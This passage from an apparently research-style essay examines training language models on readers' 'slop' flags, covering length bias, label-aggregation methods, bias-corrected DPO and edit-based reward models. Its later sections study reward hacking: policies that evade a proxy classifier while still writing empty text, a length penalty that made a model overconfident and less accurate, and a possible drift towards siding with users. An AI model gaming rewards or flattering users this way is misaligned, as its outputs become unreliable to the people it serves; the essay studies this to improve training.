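Experts who spend longer on each comparison can favor length too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys compare legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality. Tasks typically took 10 to 20 minutes. The better documents were almost always longer, so the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document in each pair until it was longer than the excellent one. Twelve attorneys who had already seen the original versions then judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

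To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that length had helped the excellent document by *L* points at first and hurt it by the same amount after the rewriting. Everything else about the document added *Q* points both times:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so about two-thirds of the original 20-point advantage was associated with length. The attorneys may still have skimmed because the documents were long, but haste doesn't explain the difference between them and the paid workers.

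Comparing two answers makes omissions visible. Someone reading an explanation of a lease may not notice that it leaves out the deposit, but will if a second explanation beside it covers the deposit. Someone reading a single text has nothing to compare it with, and mostly notices how much work it is to read.

Some evidence fits this account. In 99.3% of comparisons between the original legal documents, the better document was also the longer one. Attorneys chose the better document 66.9% of the time when they compared documents directly, but it came out ahead only 54.2% of the time when they scored documents separately. However, they scored against a list of specific criteria, which may itself have reduced the effect of length. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students who read one tutor reply at a time understood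 less after longer replies. But that study didn't vary length experimentally, and a tutor may write more when a topic is hard. Seeing answers side by side also can't be the whole explanation, since the workers who rejected padded answers saw both versions too.

Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues wanted answers to their own questions. In written comments, at least 24% asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. A LinkedIn member scrolling past a post hasn't asked a question, so extra detail may be worth nothing to them.

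However, the Stack Exchange votes came from a whole community of readers, and they also favored longer answers. Many of those readers probably had the same question as the person who asked it. The preference for longer answers may depend on whether a reader needs the information, but nobody appears to have tested this by showing the same answers to people who do and don't need them. The starting length could also matter. In the 2023 data that Chen and colleagues used, the median answer had only 57 words, and people who want more than that may still not want 600.

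People may choose long answers because those answers usually contain more of what they want. This explanation has the best support. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers without intending to add content, people usually preferred the shorter version. In the tutoring study, students understood more when a reply included concrete elaboration, even after allowing for its length.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how length can be a proxy for completeness. Six judges scored answers against lists of criteria, and among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But some of the models that wrote the answers were more than twice as wordy as others, and the two groups' average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Answers scored higher when they covered more criteria, which took extra words, but a wordy style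 did not raise scores. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) likewise found that in a widely used set of preference pairs from Anthropic, features such as length had weak effects individually and influenced learning through their combinations.

People can still mistake length for content, especially when the content is hard to check. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer but no better on the criteria that mattered for patients' safety. The attorneys may have made the same mistake when they chose the longer versions of weaker documents, but Yang and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the attorneys did, because the rewriting may also have added useful analysis.

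People can therefore reward length in comparisons and still complain about padding. A rater who picks a long answer may want its content and only tolerate the padding. Someone who flags a text is reacting to everything in it that wasn't worth reading, without a worse text to compare it with.

### What flags could add to preference pairs

Suppose someone asks how to apply for a visa. Answer A explains all eight steps but adds 200 words of reassurance. Answer B explains only four of the steps, without padding. A sensible rater picks A. The reward model learns that the longer answer won, but nothing in the pair shows that the rater wanted the eight steps and not the reassurance.

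Suppose readers prefer answer A to answer B because B leaves out half the steps. If 20% of readers would flag A as padded and 2% would flag B, the developer learns that the better answer still has a serious fault. The flags alone would be misleading, because they favor B. Together, the preference and the flags suggest that the ideal answer has A's content without the padding.

The study by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to think that complaints about length are informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their general priorities, such as how much they valued helpfulness or creativity, didn't predict this. But these participants had said they wanted shorter or longer answers, whereas people who click LinkedIn's button don't give a reason.

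The sixth premise is therefore true of ordinary preference pairs, which mix padding with content. It is less convincing when compared with pairs designed to isolate padding. A developer can have a model write padded and unpadded versions of the same answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and ask raters which they prefer. The developer then doesn't have to guess what an unknown reader meant by a click. Flags still cost little to collect and come from people who are reading for their own reasons, so they could reveal kinds of padding that a developer wouldn't have thought to test.

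### Texts that need to be long

Flags may be biased against length even when every paragraph is worth reading, because a longer text gives readers more chances to find something they dislike. Suppose each paragraph has a 2% chance of containing a phrase that makes a reader flag the whole text. For a text of *n* paragraphs, the chance of a flag is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each paragraph independently has a 2% chance of prompting a reader to flag the text, the reader has a 6% chance of flagging a text of three paragraphs and a 45% chance of flagging one of thirty, even though the writing is equally good. The real increase could be smaller, since many readers would stop long before the thirtieth paragraph. But readers who stop early may also flag a text for being long, without having seen the part that justifies its length.

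The bias would be strongest for texts that only some readers need. A full guide to taxes for freelancers will seem bloated to an employee who comes across it in a feed, and the employee's flag counts as much as a freelancer's. Legal documents, safety instructions and explanations for beginners have the same problem. In Yang and colleagues' legal tasks, the excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the weakest, so a model that learned to avoid length could leave out much of what made them excellent.

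This bias could cancel the preference for length in ordinary pairs on average and still give the wrong result for most individual texts. If each paragraph has a 2% chance of drawing a flag, removing a needless second paragraph from the answer to a simple question lowers the chance of a flag by about two percentage points. Cutting a thirty-paragraph legal memo in half lowers it by 19 points, even if every paragraph was necessary. A reward based on these flags would therefore give the policy nearly ten times as much for halving the memo as for trimming the short answer.

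## Turning flags into training labels

To train a model on slop flags, developers must first turn the flags on each text into a label. The label may be "slop" or "not slop", or a probability that the text is slop. Crude methods work with data that sites already have, but they treat every reader alike. More careful methods can account for readers' mistakes and prejudices, but they need information that a slop button doesn't collect.

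### Counts and rates

The simplest way to label texts is to set a cutoff on the number of flags, such as treating any text with at least 40 flags as slop. Dividing flags by views adjusts for audience size, but not for differences in readers' willingness to report.

Rates are unreliable when few people have seen a text. One flag from 20 viewers gives a rate of 5%, while 100 flags from 10,000 viewers give only 1%, but the single flag could easily be a stray click. A developer can correct for this by pulling each rate towards the site's average:

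adjusted rate = (F + w·m) / (V + w)

F is the number of flags, V is the number of views, m is the site's average flag rate, and w is the weight given to that average, measured in views. If m is 0.3% and w is 1,000, the adjusted rates are 0.39% and 0.94%, so the text with 100 flags now ranks as worse.

An adjusted rate still counts all flags as equally reliable, whether they come from someone who flags every second post or someone who flags only the emptiest ones.

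### Estimating each reader's error rates

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for weighting raters by their accuracy. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to such models a milestone.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each text either is slop or isn't. Each reader has two fixed rates, the share of slop they flag and the share of other texts they flag. The model also assumes that readers make their mistakes independently, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. The chance of a set of votes is then the product of the individual readers' chances, and Bayes' rule gives

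P(slop | votes) = b·L₁ / (b·L₁ + (1 − b)·L₀)

Here b is the share of all texts that are slop, L₁ is the chance of getting these votes if the text is slop, and L₀ is the chance of getting them if it isn't.

Suppose 30% of texts are slop, and three readers each flag 60% of slop and 30% of other texts. If all three flag a text, L₁ is 0.6³ = 0.216 and L₀ is 0.3³ = 0.027, so

P(slop) = 0.3 × 0.216 / (0.3 × 0.216 + 0.7 × 0.027) = 0.77

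If two readers flag the text and one passes it, L₁ is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 and L₀ is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.

| Votes | Majority verdict | Probability of slop |
|---|---|---|
| Three flags | Slop | 77% |
| Two flags, one pass | Slop | 49% |
| One flag, two passes | Not slop | 22% |
| Three passes | Not slop | 7% |

A majority vote would label the first two texts slop with equal confidence, although the second has only a 50% chance of being slop. Each flag doubles the odds of slop, because these readers are twice as likely to flag slop as other texts. A flag from a more careful reader, who flags 90% of slop and 10% of other texts, would multiply the odds by nine, slightly more than the eightfold increase from the three ordinary flags combined.

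The ordinary readers in this example agree with each other about as little as real ones do. Any two would have a kappa of about 0.08, the same as general readers had when they compared literary excerpts for Chakrabarty and colleagues.

Developers can estimate the readers' error rates from the flags themselves. They can start with a guess about each text, such as the majority verdict, and use it to estimate every reader's two error rates. They then use those rates to recalculate each text's probability of being slop, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

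Dawid-Skene can work much better than counting votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of whom were adversarial. With five raters per item, majority voting was right 87.3% of the time and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. Without the adversarial raters, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to 3–3.5 percentage points. The simulated raters presumably made independent mistakes, as the method assumes, so the gain could be smaller with real readers.

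Slop buttons don't supply the data this method needs, because they record flags but not passes. LinkedIn could collect explicit passes by asking randomly chosen members for a yes-or-no verdict. It would also need many verdicts from each member, because four votes give almost no information about a person's error rates. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes this overfitting problem and proposes simpler versions, including one in which all raters share a single set of error rates.

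A more basic difficulty is that a developer can't tell from the votes alone which category is slop. If the developer swaps the labels "slop" and "good" on every text, and swaps each reader's flagging rates for the two categories to match, the model fits the votes equally well. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore requires at least one rater whom the developer knows to be informative, such as an editor who flags slop more often than other texts. Even then, the category that best explains the votes could be "looks AI-written" and have little to do with quality.

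### Copied flags

Suppose the second and third readers in the example flagged the text only because the first one had. The developer then has only one independent flag, which raises the probability of slop to 46%, but the formula still gives 77%. The method also estimates readers' accuracy from their agreement, so its estimates would tend to be too high for people who copy one another.

Readers who don't copy can still make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n raters, their votes are worth roughly

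n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.2, the three flags would be worth about 2.1, and the probability of slop would be about 65%.

The best measurements of this effect concern AI judges. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) had a correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that even a unanimous verdict from ten judges was worth only about 3.5 votes, and that differences in model family and prompt style didn't account for the shared errors.

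People may be less alike than language models, but a vague category also encourages them to make the same errors, and a slop button comes with no instructions for applying it. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that when instructions don't settle a case, human coders rely on their own reasoning, which can make their errors systematic.

Shared errors do less harm when a developer only wants to know how much slop a whole category contains. If readers flag a share h of slop and a share f of other texts, then

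share of slop = (share flagged − f) / (h − f)

If readers flag 60% of slop (h) and 30% of other texts (f), then a category in which they flag 42% of texts is 40% slop. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that this relation doesn't require independent raters. But h and f must be known from some other source and be the same in every category.

### A bias that every reader shares

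Dawid-Skene can identify a reader who differs from the others, but it can't detect a prejudice that everyone has. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, try to remove shared prejudices from preference pairs. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known way to train a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. It gives each rater k a number θ for how much they favor some feature, such as length:

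P(k prefers A to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B + θ_k·(δ_A − δ_B))

δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. As in ordinary DPO, an answer's score r is β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), so it rises as the policy becomes more likely than the starting model to give that answer. Training adjusts the policy and the θ values together. When a rater chooses an answer with a feature they favor, their bias explains part of the choice, and the policy learns less from it. The policy learns more when a rater chooses against their own bias.

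Ferrara and colleagues tested the method by adding signatures to AI answers and simulating 60 raters, who on average leaned towards women's names by about one point. A rater with a one-point lean chooses the woman's name 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. A small model signed with women's names half the time at first, 96% of the time after ordinary DPO, and 55% of the time after the adjusted version.

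They also used 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the adjusted version removed about half of the increase. After ordinary DPO, the model's scores predicted annotators' choices 13 percentage points more accurately when the answers differed greatly in length than when they didn't, which suggests the model relied on length. The adjustment reduced this gap to two points or less. A simpler method, which directly penalizes length, removed more of the increase but left the model biased against long answers.

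One shared θ worked about as well as separate values for each rater, so a site could use the method without tracking individuals. But we can't tell from the votes how large the shared bias is. Suppose raters choose an answer without em dashes over an otherwise identical one 62% of the time, a lead of half a point. The dashes may make the writing half a point worse, or they may be harmless and the raters may all share a half-point prejudice against them. Both explanations predict the same votes, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity affects any feature. We can use votes to tell whether one rater dislikes dashes more than another, but not how much of their shared dislike is justified.

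Developers therefore have to decide for themselves whether the half point reflects a real fault or a shared bias. Treating it as a real fault would, in theory, divide the policy's odds of using the dashes by exp(0.5/β), or about 150 if β is 0.1. By default, the method treats the shared preference as bias and keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. This is a poor default for slop, because a model that already overuses a stock phrase would keep overusing it. Developers can instead set a target, or estimate the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people they know to be unbiased.

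The method also works only on features that the developer names and a program can detect. Dashes and bullet points qualify, but "sounds like a careful second-language writer" would be much harder to specify. The method learns from pairs of answers, while each flag concerns a single text, and nobody appears to have adapted it to flags.

### Asking readers for more than a click

A developer could instead ask fewer people for more detailed feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked in AI answers and tick reasons from a list. They disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer. The model that wrote the answer then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each revision was paired with the version before it, with the newer version counted as better. Because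 the two versions differed in only one place, the model could learn from each pair which passage had been wrong.

Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary comparisons. Their ratings suggest it would win about 73% of head-to-head matchups, with a plausible range of 51% to 81%. It was trained on more pairs than the other model, but a version trained on the same number did almost as well. The annotators rarely marked exactly the same passages, but this matters less here because a revision only has to fix a fault that one person noticed.

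The extra detail increased the annotators' time per pair of answers by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. That figure wouldn't apply to a slop button, because the annotators already had to read two long answers carefully, while a LinkedIn member can flag a post in a few seconds and may skip even a short menu of reasons.

In *HelpSteer3* (2025), three to five people comment on an answer, and other people then edit it to address the comments. A site could have its readers write the comments and pay editors to make the changes.

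Hiding the author also makes judgments more useful. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages retelling the same incident better matched a given style. The novelist Raymond Queneau wrote one passage and GPT-4 wrote the other. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The passages themselves didn't change, so swapping the labels was enough to raise the AI passage's share by 13.7 percentage points. The labels had a larger effect, 34.3 points, on 13 AI models that judged the same passages, so model judges would also need the author hidden.

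Readers who aren't shown the author's name can still guess who wrote something from its style. Hiding names and photographs on LinkedIn would remove prejudices about the author's identity, but not a reader's belief that dashes are a sign of AI.

### Turning edits into a reward model

An edit identifies a fault and also supplies a better version. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction. They assigned each edit to one of seven categories, such as cliché, needless explanation or lack of specific detail, and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. A batch of 25 paragraphs took about three hours and paid $100. At $4 per paragraph, editing costs far more than a click, but the writers also corrected faults that cutting wouldn't fix, such as lack of detail, where their edits usually made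 the paragraph longer.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a larger collection of 1,282 edited paragraphs for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, training on 1,000 of them. They trained some models to pick the edited version from a pair and others to predict the writer's score for a single version. The best reward model was trained on both tasks and was much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model they also tried.

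Their benchmark combines five sets of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the preferred text.

| Judge | Published authors or AI imitations | Stories ranked by experts | AI drafts and edited versions | Famous authors or student imitations | Public votes on AI writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-based reward model | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
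| Pangram's AI detector | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

The near-perfect score in the first column is weak evidence that the reward model can judge quality. The researchers assumed that the published author's text was better instead of having anyone rate the pairs. An AI detector, which doesn't assess quality, did just as well. Without that column, the reward model's average falls to 68%. The third column is better evidence, because most of its texts began as AI drafts and experts ranked them. There the reward model scored 72.6% and the detector 56.5%.

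The reward model did no better than chance at predicting public votes, the closest thing in the benchmark to readers' flags. The votes may be noisy, or the public may want different things than professional writers do. Either way, a reward model trained on experts' edits wouldn't predict well which texts ordinary readers will flag.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether the reward model's scores could help produce better writing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and product marketing. Models trained on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the original. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the original, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision.

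The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions, since a random one was only slightly better than the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons overall. They preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by less than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points, so a developer could reasonably trust large differences in score and ignore small ones.

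In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions in passages by people and AI. Passages that scored higher on a reward model of this kind contained more expressions that the writers found creative and suited to the context. A detector's estimate of how likely a passage was to be AI-written had no clear relation to creativity or fit. Chakrabarty worked on both studies, so the evidence isn't fully independent, but it supports rewarding quality directly over penalizing resemblance to AI.

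### Whether to average disagreement away

All of these methods can reduce readers' verdicts to one number. That makes more sense for provenance, where a model either wrote the passage or didn't, than for quality, where two readers may want different things.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, shows that a single verdict can discard information about how much people disagree. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people had judged how the two sentences were logically related. Kohli trained some models on the majority's answer and others on the full split of answers, such as 62%, 25% and 13%. Both kinds predicted the majority's answer about equally well, but the uncertainty of the models trained on the splits matched people's disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.49 for the others.

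Dawid-Skene did the opposite when Kohli applied it to two collections of safety ratings. It gave its chosen label a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one collection and 98% in the other, although the raters had often disagreed. It treated minority votes as mistakes and estimated that raters recognized safe items only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli notes that the method is designed to do this and would be right if each item had one correct answer.

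A split vote doesn't show whether readers have different tastes, because error alone can cause one. In the three-reader example, the readers would disagree about 72% of the slop texts through error, even though all of those texts really are slop. Recording the split is useful only if enough people vote. In Kohli's tests, about ten raters per item were enough to estimate the split fairly well, but identifying which items divided people took 20 to 50 raters.

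Differences between groups are more informative than individual split votes. For example, pooling everyone who compared the literary excerpts would hide that general readers and trained writers had opposite preferences, and Dawid-Skene might treat the trained writers as unreliable because they were outnumbered.

A developer could average votes within each audience and keep the audiences separate. If s_g is the chance that a reader in group g would flag an answer, the penalty for a given prompt could be

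s = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + …

where the weights add up to 1 and depend on whom the answer is for. The policy still gets one number, so someone has to choose the weights, but the choice is then explicit. In a pooled average, the weights depend on who happened to click.

### Comparing public flags with blind ratings

None of these methods can show whether public flags measure quality. A site could test this by inviting randomly chosen members to record whether they wrote each of their next few posts alone, had a model polish their draft, or had a model write everything. The posts would appear as usual, and the site would count their views and flags.

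Several groups would rate the same posts without seeing the author's name, photograph or flags. They could include ordinary members, professional editors, subject specialists and people who read English as a second language. Chakrabarty and colleagues' literary comparison is a good template because they preregistered their hypotheses, analyzed 28 trained readers and 516 general readers separately, and randomized the order of the texts.

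Raters would first say whether a post was worth reading, then mark any faulty passages, and finally guess who wrote it. The guess comes last because thinking about authorship can change people's standards. When writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study learned that they had preferred an AI text, some began to question their criteria for good writing. A separate group of raters could see the names and photographs, which would show how much these affect ratings.

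If ordinary readers are as inconsistent as those in the literary study, the average of 50 readers' ratings per post would have a reliability of about 0.81. Rating 800 posts this way would take 40,000 ratings. At the $2 per article that Russell and colleagues paid their readers, this would cost $80,000 for one group, though short posts would probably cost less.

The researchers would then compare flag rates by quality and origin together. Suppose they found these numbers of flags per 10,000 views:

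| Blind verdict | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | 25 |
| Poor | 10 | 30 |

Poor quality adds five flags to a post and AI authorship adds 20, independently of each other. These flags would mostly measure whether AI wrote a post, so a developer shouldn't use them as a reward for good writing.

Researchers who don't know who wrote the posts could easily mistake flags for a strong signal of quality. Suppose the sample has equal numbers of human and AI posts with similar view counts, and raters find 80% of the AI posts poor but only 30% of the human ones. Poor posts would then average about 25 flags per 10,000 views and good posts about nine, mainly because AI wrote a larger share of the poor posts than of the good ones.

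Researchers could use the same data to fill some gaps in the earlier methods by calculating how often readers flag good and poor posts and checking whether the category that Dawid-Skene finds corresponds to quality. Estimating a shared prejudice would take an extra step, because blind raters may dislike dashes as much as flaggers do. Researchers could show raters two versions of a post that differ only in their dashes and ask what, if anything, the dashes make harder to understand.

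## What happens when a model is trained against slop

The proposal's seventh premise is that a model's writing gets better when it learns to draw fewer flags. Better labels make this more likely but don't guarantee it. A slop classifier can rank existing posts well by relying on a visible feature that usually accompanies empty writing, but a model trained against that classifier may drop the feature and still write empty text.

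### One classifier, three models

Suppose half the posts on a site are empty, and stock phrases appear in 80% of the empty posts and 20% of the good ones. A classifier that detects only the phrases predicts a 50% chance of a flag for posts that contain them and 10% for posts that don't. In random pairs of one empty post and one good one, it scores the empty post as worse in 64% of pairs, scores the two equally in 32% and scores the good post as worse in 4%.

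A developer then subtracts the predicted chance of a flag from the reward, with λ at 1 and β at 0.1. If answers otherwise score the same, a fully trained policy would in theory multiply its odds of avoiding the stock phrases by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The effect on how often answers are empty depends on which answers contained the phrases in the starting model. The table compares three starting models, each of which writes empty answers half the time and uses stock phrases half the time.

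| Where the starting model uses stock phrases | Predicted flag rate, before and after | Empty answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in empty answers, as on the site | 30%, then 11% | 50%, then 21% |
| Equally in empty and good answers | 30%, then 11% | 50%, then 50% |
| 80% in good answers | 30%, then 11% | 50%, then 79% |

The predicted flag rate falls by the same amount in all three cases, so the developer can't use it to judge whether the writing improved. The third case is quite possible, because a chatbot might use stock transitions mainly in long, thorough answers and leave them out of short, evasive ones.

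### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens when a developer corrects a reward for one unwanted feature. Training may then push the policy towards another unwanted feature that the reward still favours, which they call reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it with a penalty on length:

penalized reward = R(x, y) − λ · n / 100

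R is the reward model's score and n is the number of tokens in the answer, so with λ at 8, every extra 100 tokens subtracts 8 points. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers of at most 256 tokens, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers ran 600 training steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each setting.

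| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended trivia answered correctly | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

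The penalty shortened the answers, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But at the strongest setting, accuracy on open-ended trivia was 15 percentage points lower than without the penalty, and stated confidence was four points higher. Confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty left all of these figures about where they started, so the penalty caused the change.

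Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shortening an answer removes hedges such as "I'm not certain", and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. They didn't directly test whether the reward model was making the policy more confident, so the experiment is good evidence that the penalty did harm but weaker evidence of how. Most of the growing gap between confidence and accuracy came from lost accuracy, which missing hedges alone wouldn't explain. The size of that loss is also uncertain, since trivia accuracy at the strongest setting could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 52%. The researchers tested only one small policy and one reward model, and a single language model graded the trivia answers.

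### Why a fixed test can't certify success

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to true quality and to the unwanted features that the developer *didn't* target.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

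They classify the strongest length penalty as harmful substitution. Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which texts the developer used to estimate them, for example whether people or language models rated those texts.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of texts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. In the proof, each answer has three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The original reward adds up all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The features follow bell curves, and dropping length from the reward changes a fully trained policy's average on another feature by

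−(correlation between length and that feature in the starting model's answers) / β

The table shows four starting models, with β set to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
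| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same test texts, reward and correction, so every score a developer could calculate from those texts is the same too. Even knowing the true quality of every test text wouldn't help the developer predict the outcome, because it depends on the starting model.

The word "substitution" is a little misleading because the classification counts any change in an unwanted feature, including the drops in confidence in the second and third rows. A length penalty that also reduced flattery would count as contaminated. The proof also shows only that fixed tests can fail, not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of the resulting policies, as measured by the other reward models. A fixed test can therefore be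 informative without being conclusive.

A second proof shows that a developer can identify the outcome by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. The comparison requires measuring true quality and every relevant unwanted feature in both policies' answers, and for slop, true quality is the hardest thing to measure.

One published correction adjusts reward scores to stop length from predicting them. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts. But a developer who picks the best of several answers compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, using the corrected scores to choose answers to school mathematics problems lowered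 accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind, and none reported the evidence needed to certify success. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, counting the researchers' own re-tests of two. Twelve others reported better quality after training but didn't track a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the trained policy's quality.

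### What a slop penalty might encourage

None of these experiments used slop flags, so they are only indirect evidence about a slop penalty. A slop penalty and a length penalty both subtract λ times a number from the ordinary score. If longer texts attract more flags, a slop penalty would partly penalize length and might remove the same useful hedges.

Training against the traits readers associate with AI could have other side effects. The Vermont students associated neutrality with AI, so a model trained on their flags might take sides on questions that call for balance. It might also become more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 AI responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A preference for short answers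 could therefore favour siding with the user, although the length penalty had no reliable effect on this kind of behaviour in the training experiment.

A slop penalty might be harder to evade than a length penalty because a good slop predictor responds to many faults. A policy that replaced padding with empty slang might still get a low score, but only if the predictor had been trained on empty writing in many styles. The developer could also collect new flags on the policy's answers, retrain the predictor and repeat. That should catch substitutes that readers notice, such as a new catchphrase. It would probably miss unwarranted certainty, because a confident wrong answer doesn't look careless.

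### Removing overused phrases without flags

Developers don't need readers' flags to find a model's catchphrases. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, find them by counting. They have a model write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts, then calculate for each word or phrase

ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

For the model Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was about 85,500 for the name "Elara" and about 1,200 for the combination "heart hammered ribs", with common words left out.

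A program can use the resulting list to check text as the model writes it. When a banned phrase appears, the program returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. A developer can make the ban weak enough that a user who asks for an essay on tapestries still gets the word "tapestry". Backtracking cuts output speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

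The other way is to train the model to avoid the phrases. Each training example contains an unfinished text, the first token of a banned phrase and several sensible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, training makes "Elara" less likely and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely. The penalty for each alternative is

w · log(1 + exp(m − (y_alternative − y_banned)))

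where the y values are the model's raw scores for the two tokens and m is the lead that the alternative should reach. The weight w shrinks as the lead grows and becomes zero once it reaches m, so training stops pushing. Two further terms keep the model's scores close to their original values, with more freedom for the tokens in the example than for the rest of the vocabulary.

Paech and colleagues compared this method with ordinary DPO, using the same examples. The table gives the results for 8,000 banned patterns.

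| Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| Antislop training | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

Antislop training clearly did less damage than DPO, but with 2,000 banned patterns, the long-story score still fell from 51.3 to 47.5 and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 56%. Language models assigned both writing scores, and in the slop study by Shaib and colleagues, AI judges agreed poorly with copy-editors, so a comparison by human readers would be more convincing.

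A developer needs to measure writing quality separately, because the model with the fewest banned patterns may still write badly. When the researchers removed the mechanism that stops training at the margin, the reduction in banned patterns rose to 98%, the largest of any version, but writing quality fell sharply to 19.6.

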